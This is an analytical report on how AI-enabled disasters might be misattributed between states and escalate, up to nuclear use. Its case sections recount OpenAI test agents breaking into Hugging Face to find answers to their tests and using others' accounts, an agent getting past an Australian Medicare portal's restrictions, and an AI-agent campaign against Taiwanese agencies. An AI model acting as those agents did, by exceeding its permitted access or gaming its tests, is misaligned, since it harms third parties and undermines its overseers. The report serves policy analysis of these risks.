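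A flash war requires both sides to have given machines permission to fire back. After a blackout or an epidemic, leaders would normally have days to consider their response. The argument about speed is therefore strong for a clash between autonomous weapons but weak for most other AI disasters. In an intermediate case, people still decide but have less time. According to AI Frontiers, hypersonic missiles, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut the time for judging a nuclear attack from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options early and had time to discard them.

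Inexperience could make the first disaster harder to contain than later ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability may change as people learn more about the systems. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that leaders with no similar cases to learn from could make big errors while appearing to act reasonably, but adds that acting less than fully rationally does not by itself lead to war.

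The hardest problem may be that no person carried out the act. Saddam Hussein could say that his pilot had made a mistake, and his government could order other pilots to take more care. But if an escaped AI system is still running on servers in a dozen countries, nobody can credibly promise that it will stop. Its developer may not know why it acted, and the developer's government may not want to accept responsibility for a private company's product.

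But a government can take responsibility for something it neither intended nor controlled. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite, Kosmos 954, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris from its reactor across northern Canada. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was at fault. The Soviet Union eventually paid Canada three million Canadian dollars. Governments have no similar agreement for AI, but they could write one without first solving misalignment.

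### Containment without reform

Containing an incident means stopping it from growing into a larger conflict, which can be done without removing its cause. After the EP-3 collision, American surveillance flights resumed within about six weeks, and Chinese fighters went on intercepting them. The two governments did not agree on rules for such encounters until 2015. In 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts over the previous two years, more than in the decade before that.

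An AI disaster could end the same way. The companies would restore service, the governments would settle the compensation, and developers would keep building systems with the fault that caused the harm. The existential risk would then be the same as before the disaster. A quiet settlement would also make the disaster a poor warning shot by the MIRI researchers' criteria, since few people would remember it.

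People who expect governments to contain an incident may still want reform. Karl Mueller is one of the four RAND researchers who think AI is unlikely to cause a major war, yet he and Frelinger also proposed the "rideout" strategy, which calls for the United States to put measures against strategic disaster first, whatever course AI development takes. But trying to calm a crisis can keep governments from finding out what went wrong. Washington closed the *Stark* affair without hearing from the pilot. After an AI disaster, a government anxious to reassure a rival might announce that the cause was a software error, now fixed, before its engineers knew whether the system would do the same thing again.

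## Could governments tell who or what was to blame?

Poland and its allies could explain the missile at Przewodów within a day because they had tracked it in flight. After an AI disaster, investigators would seldom have anything as good, and they would have four separate questions to answer:

- Which machine did the harm? The answer is a set of computers and accounts, and the AI model running on them.
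- Who operated it? It might be a company, a criminal group, an intelligence service, or nobody who knew what the system was doing.
- Was a state behind the operator? A government may have ordered the act, paid for it, tolerated it or known nothing.
- Did anyone intend the harm?

A government can answer one of these questions correctly and still get the others badly wrong. In the hypothetical attack on American hospitals and water plants, officials correctly found that the AI system ran partly on Chinese servers, then wrongly concluded that China had sent it.

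### How investigators attribute a cyberattack

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's influential paper *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) describes how governments decide who was behind a cyberattack. Investigators first examine how the intruders got in and what they did. They then reconstruct the whole operation, including its planning, cost and probable aims. Finally, political leaders and their advisers judge who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree and reject the common claim that it is impossible online. In their view, it depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and the attackers' mistakes. Politics also matters, because a government decides how much effort a case deserves and whether to publish the result.

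Many of the useful clues to who carried out a cyberattack come from human habits. Intruders reuse code and rented servers, work office hours in their own time zone, leave notes in their own language, and choose victims that interest their employer. A skilled, long and expensive operation suggests a state. Intelligence agencies also draw on intercepted messages and informants, which they are reluctant to reveal. In December 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures, 25 days after it came to light. Many outside experts found the published evidence thin. The New York Times reported the next month that American spies had been inside North Korean networks for years.

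The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that the worst attacks should be the easiest to attribute. They need long preparation, which leaves more traces, and the victim will spend far more on finding the culprit. This is a fair reason for optimism about attributing a mid-scale disaster, but it depends on great harm taking a large human effort.

Attackers can also forge clues. During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, malicious software later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the organisers' Wi-Fi, website and ticketing. Analysts found code that resembled the work of North Korean hackers, and some saw similarities to Chinese groups. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that hidden information about how the program was built did not match the program itself, which showed that someone had planted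 part of the evidence pointing to North Korea. About two weeks after the attack, American officials told The Washington Post that Russian military intelligence was responsible and had tried to frame North Korea. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian officers over this and other attacks.

North Korea was a plausible suspect, but it had sent athletes to the Games and its relations with Seoul were improving. Retaliating against North Korea based on the first clues would have wrecked that progress and left the real attackers unpunished. The organisers had restored most services by the next morning, so nobody needed to act before the analysts had finished investigating.

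### What changes when nobody is in charge

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, leaves fewer of these human traces. It can work at any hour, and the language it writes in may reflect its instructions or training rather than anyone's nationality. It can also write new tools instead of reusing ones an analyst might recognise. If a company's test can accidentally produce a sophisticated attack, sophistication no longer suggests that a state was responsible. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack concludes that defenders should stop assuming that sophisticated operations need continuous human direction.

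Motive is an even worse guide. Investigators usually ask who would gain from an attack, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because it might hold answers to the tests they were taking. Looking for Hugging Face's enemies would not have led investigators to that motive. The agents also used other people's accounts and servers, so parts of the trail led to people who weren't involved.

A calculation shows how hard it can be to recognise an accident, even for investigators who reason well. Suppose that several power companies fail at once, and that before looking at the evidence investigators think it 60% likely that a state is responsible, 30% likely that criminals are, and 10% likely that an unsupervised agent is. They then learn that the attack moved at machine speed with no visible operator. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each explanation $H_i$ after evidence $E$:

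$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

The likelihood, $P(E \mid H_i)$, is the chance of seeing this evidence if the explanation is true. All the numbers below are invented.

| Explanation | Probability before | Likelihood of the evidence | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state | 60% | 0.3 | 0.18 | 55% |
| Criminals | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 18% |
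| An unsupervised agent | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 27% |

The evidence is three times as likely if an unsupervised agent was responsible as if a state was, and it nearly triples the agent's probability. The state is still the leading suspect because investigators thought it much more likely to begin with. The agent would now be at least as likely as the state only if they had initially thought it at least a third as likely, and in a year of bad relations they might not have.

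One adviser could therefore tell a president that the evidence points towards an accident while another says a state is still the most likely culprit, and both would be right. The 55% is also the combined probability for all states. If investigators assigned two-thirds of that to China, a retaliatory attack on China would have only about a 36% chance of hitting the country responsible.

The likelihoods will also change once intelligence services routinely use AI agents, because their operations will often show machine speed and no visible operator. The same accident would then look much more like an attack. If the chance of seeing these signs in a state operation rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the final probability that a state was responsible rises to 78%, and the probability that an unsupervised agent was responsible falls to 13%.

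One good clue can reverse these odds. Suppose a developer searches its own records and finds passwords that the victim knows an intruder stole. If such a match is 80% likely when the developer's agent is responsible and 1% likely otherwise, the probability that an unsupervised agent was responsible rises from 27% to about 97%. Investigators found a clue of this kind in July 2026.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI

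Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's later report give this sequence:

- 11–13 July: Agents in an OpenAI security test break into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it. It does not know which model the attacker used, and names no operator. It has told law enforcement.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack has affected its own data.
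- 19 July: An alert at OpenAI leads staff to strange activity in a test. Nobody yet connects it with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirms that it has already replaced two of them because of the attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

Within hours, Hugging Face worked out what the intruder had done by using AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. But the log did not show who the operator was. Finding that out took until a week after the attack ended, and depended on a company examining its own records and sharing what it found. The agents had been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

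OpenAI could have found the answer sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity. Staff correctly traced it to a security test and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

Some details were still wrong after the main answer was public. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face issued a correction on 30 July about outside infrastructure involved in the attack. An unknown third party had set up one of the systems and labelled it with the name of an existing security test. The error did little harm in this case, but in a crisis between states a similarly misleading label could lead investigators to suspect the wrong country.

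People still disagree about whether anyone intended the harm. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam quoted in the Korea Times, objects that people decided to switch off specific safeguards and that the system followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University thought the attack was almost entirely self-directed. Both views can be true, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen Hugging Face as a target, but people did set up a dangerous test with inadequate containment. The dispute is therefore about how much blame they deserve for carelessness.

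Both companies were American, and they cooperated within days. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would have had to take an American company's word that its unreleased model had acted alone.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the victim did not even know that anything had happened. An OpenAI agent got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The following dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages released in November:

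- 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia): An internal agent researching medical spending gets past the portal's restrictions and retrieves public and non-public data.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of past tests and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public.
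- 11 September: Agency staff find the email in their daily check of that inbox.
- 15 September: They confirm the weakness, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office learns of the incident.

OpenAI first emailed the agency 84 days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. It had known about the intrusion for at least 29 of those days. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the case public on 23 September in New York. He also wanted the inquiry to establish why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

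OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. This partly explains the slow response, and a disaster would have got more attention. But if the agent had also crashed a payment system that hospitals relied on, Australian investigators would have started looking for criminals or a foreign intelligence service in June. The records showing the true cause were at OpenAI, and nobody reviewed them until August.

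Governments, like companies, sometimes want to control when information is released. In one of the text messages, a security official at Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. In a dispute between rivals, one side could mistake such ordinary caution for a cover-up.

### The attack on Taiwanese agencies

In early July somebody used AI agents to attack several government agencies in Taiwan for about four days. Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security began issuing warnings on 20 July. On 12 August Dream, an Israeli security company, published an account of the operation without naming the targeted government, and the Financial Times identified the agencies as Taiwanese. Taiwan confirmed an attack the next day.

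Dream recovered about 1,400 of the attackers' working files, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. The files showed that the operation used openly available agent software, with up to eight agents working at once. The agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

Investigators thus had unusually rich evidence about the machines, but there was still no public answer about who operated them. Dream did not blame any state, but Blu Radio's *La ciberdefensa de Taiwán neutralizó un ciberataque con inteligencia artificial* reports that the internal messages were in simplified Chinese. That script is used in mainland China, but also in Singapore and Malaysia, and attackers can plant such clues, as happened with Olympic Destroyer. The Financial Times went further than Dream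 and called the attackers "suspected Chinese hackers", as quoted in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026).

Taiwan's government had good reason to suspect China first, since it had counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025. Yet its statement referred only to an "overseas source" (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). The ministry also said it had fully investigated the sources of the attack, so it may know more than it has published. That would fit Rid and Buchanan's view that deciding what to say in public is a political judgement, separate from identifying the attacker.

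It was also unclear how much the agents had done by themselves. The ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI assistance, though some headlines called the attack fully autonomous. Cris Thomas, a security researcher, told Blanchard and Satter that a capable human must have chosen the target and set the objective. Anyone can run open software on their own computers, so no large developer had records that could reveal the operator, unlike in the two OpenAI cases.

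### The American outages of November 2026

Government and companies had to explain a different kind of event in November, when a series of important American systems failed within six days. This table lists the causes that the organisations or officials gave, as collected in ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*.

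| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft email | A hidden defect that overwhelmed servers |
| 13 November | Air traffic systems, halting flights nationwide for more than four hours | Network equipment work in Arkansas that overloaded an older system |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase online banking | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines crew systems | A "technology issue" |
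| 17 November | Apple services, including Apple Pay | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott hotel sign-ins | A technical issue |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency | Routine maintenance |

Many people suspected something worse. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, told the Los Angeles Times that coincidence was statistically improbable and that the systems might share a vendor, an update or some AI. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind the failures but could not rule it out. Officials added to the suspicion by changing their explanation of the halted flights. Four days later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the root cause was still unclear.

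The coincidence may be less remarkable than it looks. To use invented figures, if 100 organisations are prominent enough to make national news and each has four noticeable failures a year, the country should expect nearly eight a week. In another week, few people would have connected a hotel chain's sign-in trouble with an airline delay. People looked for a pattern this time because of the nationwide halt to flights, which was much rarer.

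The Trump administration denied that the outages were an attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack", according to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of malicious actors. Clayton also said that threats from Iran had substantially increased, but he did not connect them with the outages.

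Officials were less consistent about AI. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said with "98% certainty" that there was no cyberattack, but he also said that AI was probably the cause of the outages. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that he was relying on an unnamed person in the technology industry, who believed AI was rewriting programs faster than older systems could handle. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought AI was exposing so many weaknesses that organisations were rushing to repair them. Duffy said the aviation agency's own AI tool had played no role.

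These statements don't all conflict, since an AI tool at one agency could have been blameless while AI elsewhere forced hurried repairs. But nobody has published evidence for Mullin's claim, and the stated causes fit ordinary maintenance failures. If Warner is right, AI contributed to the failures without attacking anything, and asking who operated the system wouldn't identify who was to blame.

The administration accused no foreign government and announced no retaliation. This slightly supports the case for containment, because public alarm did not push leaders into naming a culprit. But it was an easy test, since the organisations had innocent explanations within days and the outages caused nothing like the mass deaths that would make people demand punishment.

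### When a state answers for a company's AI

Proof that an American company's system caused the harm would not by itself make the United States legally responsible. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules on state responsibility that courts and governments widely use. Under these rules, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, such as its armed forces, even when they exceed their orders. A private company's conduct counts as the state's only in special cases, chiefly when the company exercises governmental powers, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

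Courts require a high degree of control before they hold a state responsible for what others do. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make it responsible for all their abuses. It would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By this test, nothing now public makes the United States responsible for what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face or Medicare. It would be responsible for what a US Navy autonomous vessel did, and might be responsible for what a model did while a company was running it on the Pentagon's instructions.

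A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. By analogy, a government that knew an escaped AI system was attacking hospitals abroad, and could stop it, might be responsible if it did nothing. Governments disagree about whether this duty to act is binding in cyberspace or only a voluntary standard.

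If the duty depends on what a government knows, it also gives governments a reason not to ask their companies about accidents, since one that never asks may have a better defence than one that does. But the order restricting Anthropic's models in June showed that Washington can intervene quickly, which would make it harder to claim after a disaster that it had been unable to act.

An injured state that retaliates also takes a legal risk. It may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise break its obligations, but only against a state that is actually responsible. An honest mistake about who was responsible is no excuse. Armed self-defence has stricter conditions. In October 1987 the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms three days after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker near Kuwait. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had not proved that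 Iran fired the missile, but the ruling came in 2003, too late to prevent the attack on the platforms.

Domestic law also has a gap when nobody intended the harm. The Medicare intrusion broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November the government accepted the proposals of a review into the case, including deadlines for reporting AI incidents, and promised to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm. Such an offence would let courts punish a careless developer without proof that anyone intended the harm. A foreign government could also demand a prosecution instead of retaliating.

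### What would settle the question

Complete logs would help most. Regulators could require developers to keep records of what their agents do, store copies where the company can't alter them, and search them quickly when a victim supplies a suspicious address or password. Matching records solved the Hugging Face case in about a day once OpenAI started looking. But this still depends on the developer searching its records and admitting what it finds, even when the admission may ruin the company.

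Agents could also carry identification. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that link a running system to information about it, including who is responsible for it. In August 2026 more than 120 technology organisations proposed a shared way to track and report rogue agents, according to the newsletter AI Central. Identifiers would help with accidents by legitimate companies if agents could not remove or fake them. They would help little with an operator like the one in Taiwan, who has no reason to use them. Logs and identifiers may not be enough to trace a pathogen made with AI advice, and the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.

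A joint investigation would make the findings easier to believe, and civil aviation offers a useful model. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative. After an AI disaster, the injured state could lead while the developer's state took part and secured the company's records. Both states would have to reveal things they prefer to hide, such as the design of an advanced model or the weaknesses of a power grid.

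Governments have thwarted such inquiries before by hiding evidence. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, the Soviet navy secretly recovered the flight recorders, and investigators could not read them until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

An inquiry's findings can also be less widely accepted if it leaves out the suspect's allies. In 2010 a South Korean-led inquiry, with experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, found that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. China had not taken part and never endorsed the finding. If American investigators blamed a Chinese AI system for a disaster, China would be even less likely to accept a report that its own engineers had been unable to check.

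## When could a non-nuclear disaster bring a nuclear response?

A government that blames a rival for a disaster, rightly or wrongly, will normally consider sanctions, cyberattacks and conventional strikes long before nuclear weapons. But most nuclear powers refuse to rule out a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. A state's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. Rivals can learn from it what to fear, and advisers can cite it to a frightened president. It doesn't reliably predict what the state would do, because war plans are secret and a leader in a crisis can ignore earlier statements.

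### What the nuclear powers have declared

The first Trump administration set out the broadest American policy on nuclear responses to non-nuclear attacks in the US Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*. The United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", but these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The examples were attacks on the population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or the systems that warn of an attack. The administration said the list was incomplete, and never specified how many deaths would make an attack "significant".

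The Biden administration dropped the examples from the US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. It called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons, but kept a "narrow range of contingencies" in which they might also deter other attacks with "strategic effect". It had considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but rejected this because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do damage on a strategic scale. The 2022 wording sounds more restrained but makes little difference for an AI disaster, since a president who wanted to call a blackout "strategic" could do so under either text.

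Nothing had formally replaced these texts by late 2026. In March Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no new posture review and thought the first Trump administration's declaratory policy "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). In August he and the head of Strategic Command confirmed that declaratory policy would stay the same, as Liang (2026) reports in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. They didn't say whether that meant the 2018 or the 2022 wording, so a cautious planner in Beijing would assume the broader one.

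Both administrations also promised not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none and that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). This promise would cover Brazil if a Brazilian company's AI system blacked out Texas, but it would not cover China, Russia or North Korea. In the 2018 text, the United States reserved the right to adjust the promise as the technology for non-nuclear strategic attacks spread.

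President Putin approved Russia's current policy, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024), on 19 November 2024. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state" was in jeopardy, as quoted by Harvard's Belfer Center. The threshold is now a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. Russia also reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to the use of biological or chemical weapons, and to hostile action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The 2020 text had a similar condition about critical sites. That condition isn't limited to attacks with bombs and missiles, so it could cover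 a cyber intrusion.

China is the only one of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states with an unconditional no-first-use pledge. Its 2019 defence white paper, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and a white paper on arms control repeated the pledge in November 2025. Some American officials doubt that China would keep it if it were losing a war. An internal Chinese military textbook from 2004 discussed lowering the threshold for nuclear use if an enemy threatened conventional strikes on nuclear plants, large dams or major cities. Chinese officials have never publicly adopted that idea.

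The United Kingdom says it would use nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies, and it is deliberately vague about what those circumstances are. In 2021 it reserved the right to review its promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states if "emerging technologies" threatened an impact comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons. AI could plausibly be such a technology, although the government did not name it.

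French nuclear policy is meant to protect the country's "vital interests", which the president defines and no government has ever listed in full. In 2006 President Jacques Chirac warned that leaders who used terrorist means against France would face a response that might be conventional or "of a different kind". A government that armed a terrorist group with an AI-designed pathogen would seem to fit his warning.

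The table shows how these policies would apply to three kinds of AI-enabled disaster if the injured government believed another nuclear power had caused the harm on purpose. "Yes" means only that the policy would let the government consider a nuclear response.

| Policy | A blackout that kills thousands | An engineered epidemic | An intrusion into nuclear warning systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
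| United States, 2022 | If it had "strategic effect" | If it had "strategic effect" | If it had "strategic effect" |
| Russia, 2024 | Unclear, since the wording refers to conventional weapons | Yes | Yes, if it would disrupt a nuclear response |
| China | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| France | If vital interests were at stake | If vital interests were at stake | If vital interests were at stake |

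### Would an accident count as an attack?

None of these published policies answers the question. Words such as "attack", "aggression" and "adversary" suggest that somebody chose to do harm, so they don't naturally cover a company's escaped AI system. A government that understood that the harm was accidental would have no obvious reason to interpret them more broadly.

But a state hit by a disaster has to act on what it believes caused it, and after the Hugging Face attack even OpenAI took days to learn that its own agents were responsible. Some disasters would also be only partly accidental. If an intelligence service sent an AI agent to spy on a rival's power grid and the agent shut the grid down by mistake, the intrusion would be deliberate but the blackout would not. The *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial but influential guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, discusses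 a similar case in which espionage unexpectedly wrecks infrastructure. The majority view it reports is that whether an operation is an "armed attack" depends only on its scale and effects, not on intention. On that view, the injured state could claim a right of self-defence, but it would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, which would be very hard for a nuclear strike.

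### Interference that looks like the start of a first strike

A state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the satellites, radars, computers and radio links that warn of an attack and carry the order to launch. A country planning a nuclear first strike would want to disable these systems before launching its missiles, so a state whose NC3 fails during a confrontation has to wonder whether missiles are about to follow.

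James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) why this could happen even if nobody was planning a nuclear attack. Many of the systems are entangled, meaning that they serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for instance, watch for nuclear missiles but also help defend bases and ships against conventional ones. In a conventional war over Taiwan, China would have a strong military reason to disable them. If it did, the United States would lose part of its ability to detect a nuclear attack.

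Acton described three ways such a strike could lead to nuclear use. The victim may mistake an attack meant to win the conventional war for preparation for a nuclear one, which he called misinterpreted warning. It may also fear that its own nuclear forces won't survive and feel pressure to use them early, a danger strategists call crisis instability. Finally, it may think it is about to lose its chance to limit the damage of a nuclear war, because missile defences work badly without early warning. Acton called this pressure the damage-limitation window. Cyber operations add a further problem, because a victim that finds an intruder in a warning system can't easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage.

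The pressure to strike first depends on two beliefs, which a little arithmetic can separate. Suppose a country would suffer damage $D$ if its rival struck first, and a smaller amount $c$, from the rival's surviving weapons, if it struck first itself. If $p$ is the probability that the rival is really about to strike, and the country suffers nothing if the alarm is false and it waits, then striking first reduces its expected damage only when

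$$p > \frac{c}{D}$$

If $D$ is 100 and the rival has submarines that nobody can find, $c$ might be 90, and leaders would have to be more than 90% sure that an attack was coming before striking first. If they thought that AI had found most of the submarines, $c$ might fall to 30, and a suspicion of just over 30% would be enough. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the horror of killing millions of people over a false alarm. AI could add to the danger in two ways. An unexplained failure in a warning system would raise $p$, and better methods of finding hidden weapons would lower $c$. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

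Acton was writing about deliberate strikes in wartime. In an AI accident, nobody would have chosen the target, but it is uncertain how easily an escaped agent could reach NC3. The agents of 2026 got into a commercial platform and a public statistics portal, while the most sensitive nuclear networks are isolated and have backups. In peacetime, people also tend to look for an ordinary explanation first. In October 2010, an American base in Wyoming lost its normal communications with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force traced the fault to a circuit card, and nobody put forces on alert. The same fault during a war with China would have been much more alarming.

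Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, judge that AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons is considerably more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons are. Washington and Beijing have both said that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*. These commitments rule out a machine launching missiles on its own authority, but they don't prevent a president from acting on false information.

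China's no-first-use pledge has the same limitation. The Pentagon believes China is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before incoming warheads land. If an AI system corrupted the warning data, Chinese leaders could start a nuclear war while believing they were keeping their promise.

### Mass deaths blamed on a state

If a pandemic killed millions of Americans and the government traced it to a Chinese or North Korean laboratory, the pandemic would fit the 2018 policy better than almost any other AI disaster. The public would be grieving and furious, and a president might fear that a weak response would invite another release.

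Yet this is probably the least likely of the three routes to nuclear use, because an epidemic gives leaders time and a nuclear strike would not cure anyone. A strike would also be extremely dangerous if the culprit could retaliate. Investigators may need years to be sure who caused an epidemic. In autumn 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and some officials and commentators suspected Iraq. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, but it closed the case only in 2010, and a scientific panel later said the laboratory evidence alone could not prove that he was responsible.

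North Korea is the most likely exception. It has a small arsenal that American planners may hope to destroy, and few people would give it the benefit of the doubt. The 2022 review explicitly kept a role for nuclear weapons in deterring non-nuclear "strategic attacks" by North Korea. Even then, an American president would have devastating conventional options and would have to consider China's response and the effects of fallout on South Korea.

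### Conventional retaliation that escalates

An AI disaster would more plausibly lead to nuclear war through several steps of conventional escalation. Suppose the United States blames China for a lethal blackout and fires conventional missiles at the military units it holds responsible. China fires back at American bases in Japan and Guam. The two countries are then in a conventional war, and each has the usual reasons to escalate if it is losing, largely regardless of the disaster that started it.

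Entanglement, the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces, makes this worse because a strike on a conventional target may hit nuclear forces by accident. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American attack on DF-26 launchers could destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy contains a more direct danger. It allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off and are crossing its border. A large conventional reprisal could meet that condition before any weapon had hit Russia.

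American planning in 2026 was moving towards more limited nuclear options for a war of this kind. Liang reports that the Pentagon's strategy review will recommend adding them, which probably means more short-range, lower-yield weapons. Colby argued that threatening an all-out strike was not credible, since a president might refuse to order it, and that the country needed choices that would not lead to "an inexorable spiral". Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, said that more such weapons would make an enemy less likely to consider using its own. The danger is that a president whose war is going badly may be more willing to order a nuclear strike if a small one is available, and nobody knows from experience whether a nuclear war can stay small once it starts.

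This route also requires that every attempt to stop the fighting fail, so it is unlikely. It is still the most worrying of the three, because no leader has to decide that a blackout justifies a nuclear response.

### The argument over ambiguity

Defenders of the American policy think vagueness deters catastrophic attacks. If Washington promised a nuclear response only to nuclear weapons, an enemy could work out how much damage it could do by other means. When the Pentagon published the 2018 list, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan said that "this clarification is stabilizing", as *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018) reported. General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking American officer, argued that a non-nuclear attack on infrastructure could be catastrophic. He said the idea was already in the 2010 review but "we just didn't say what we meant",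 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal*. Another reason the Biden administration kept some vagueness was that certain allies are especially vulnerable to non-nuclear attack and rely on American protection.

Critics reply that the policy allows more kinds of events to lead to nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* called even the 2022 version "risky". The most developed version of this argument is the political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Commitment Trap* (2000), which examines nuclear threats meant to deter chemical and biological attacks. Sagan accepts that such threats may deter, but argues that if an attack comes anyway, a president who made the threat will feel pressure to carry it out to protect the country's credibility, even if he was bluffing.

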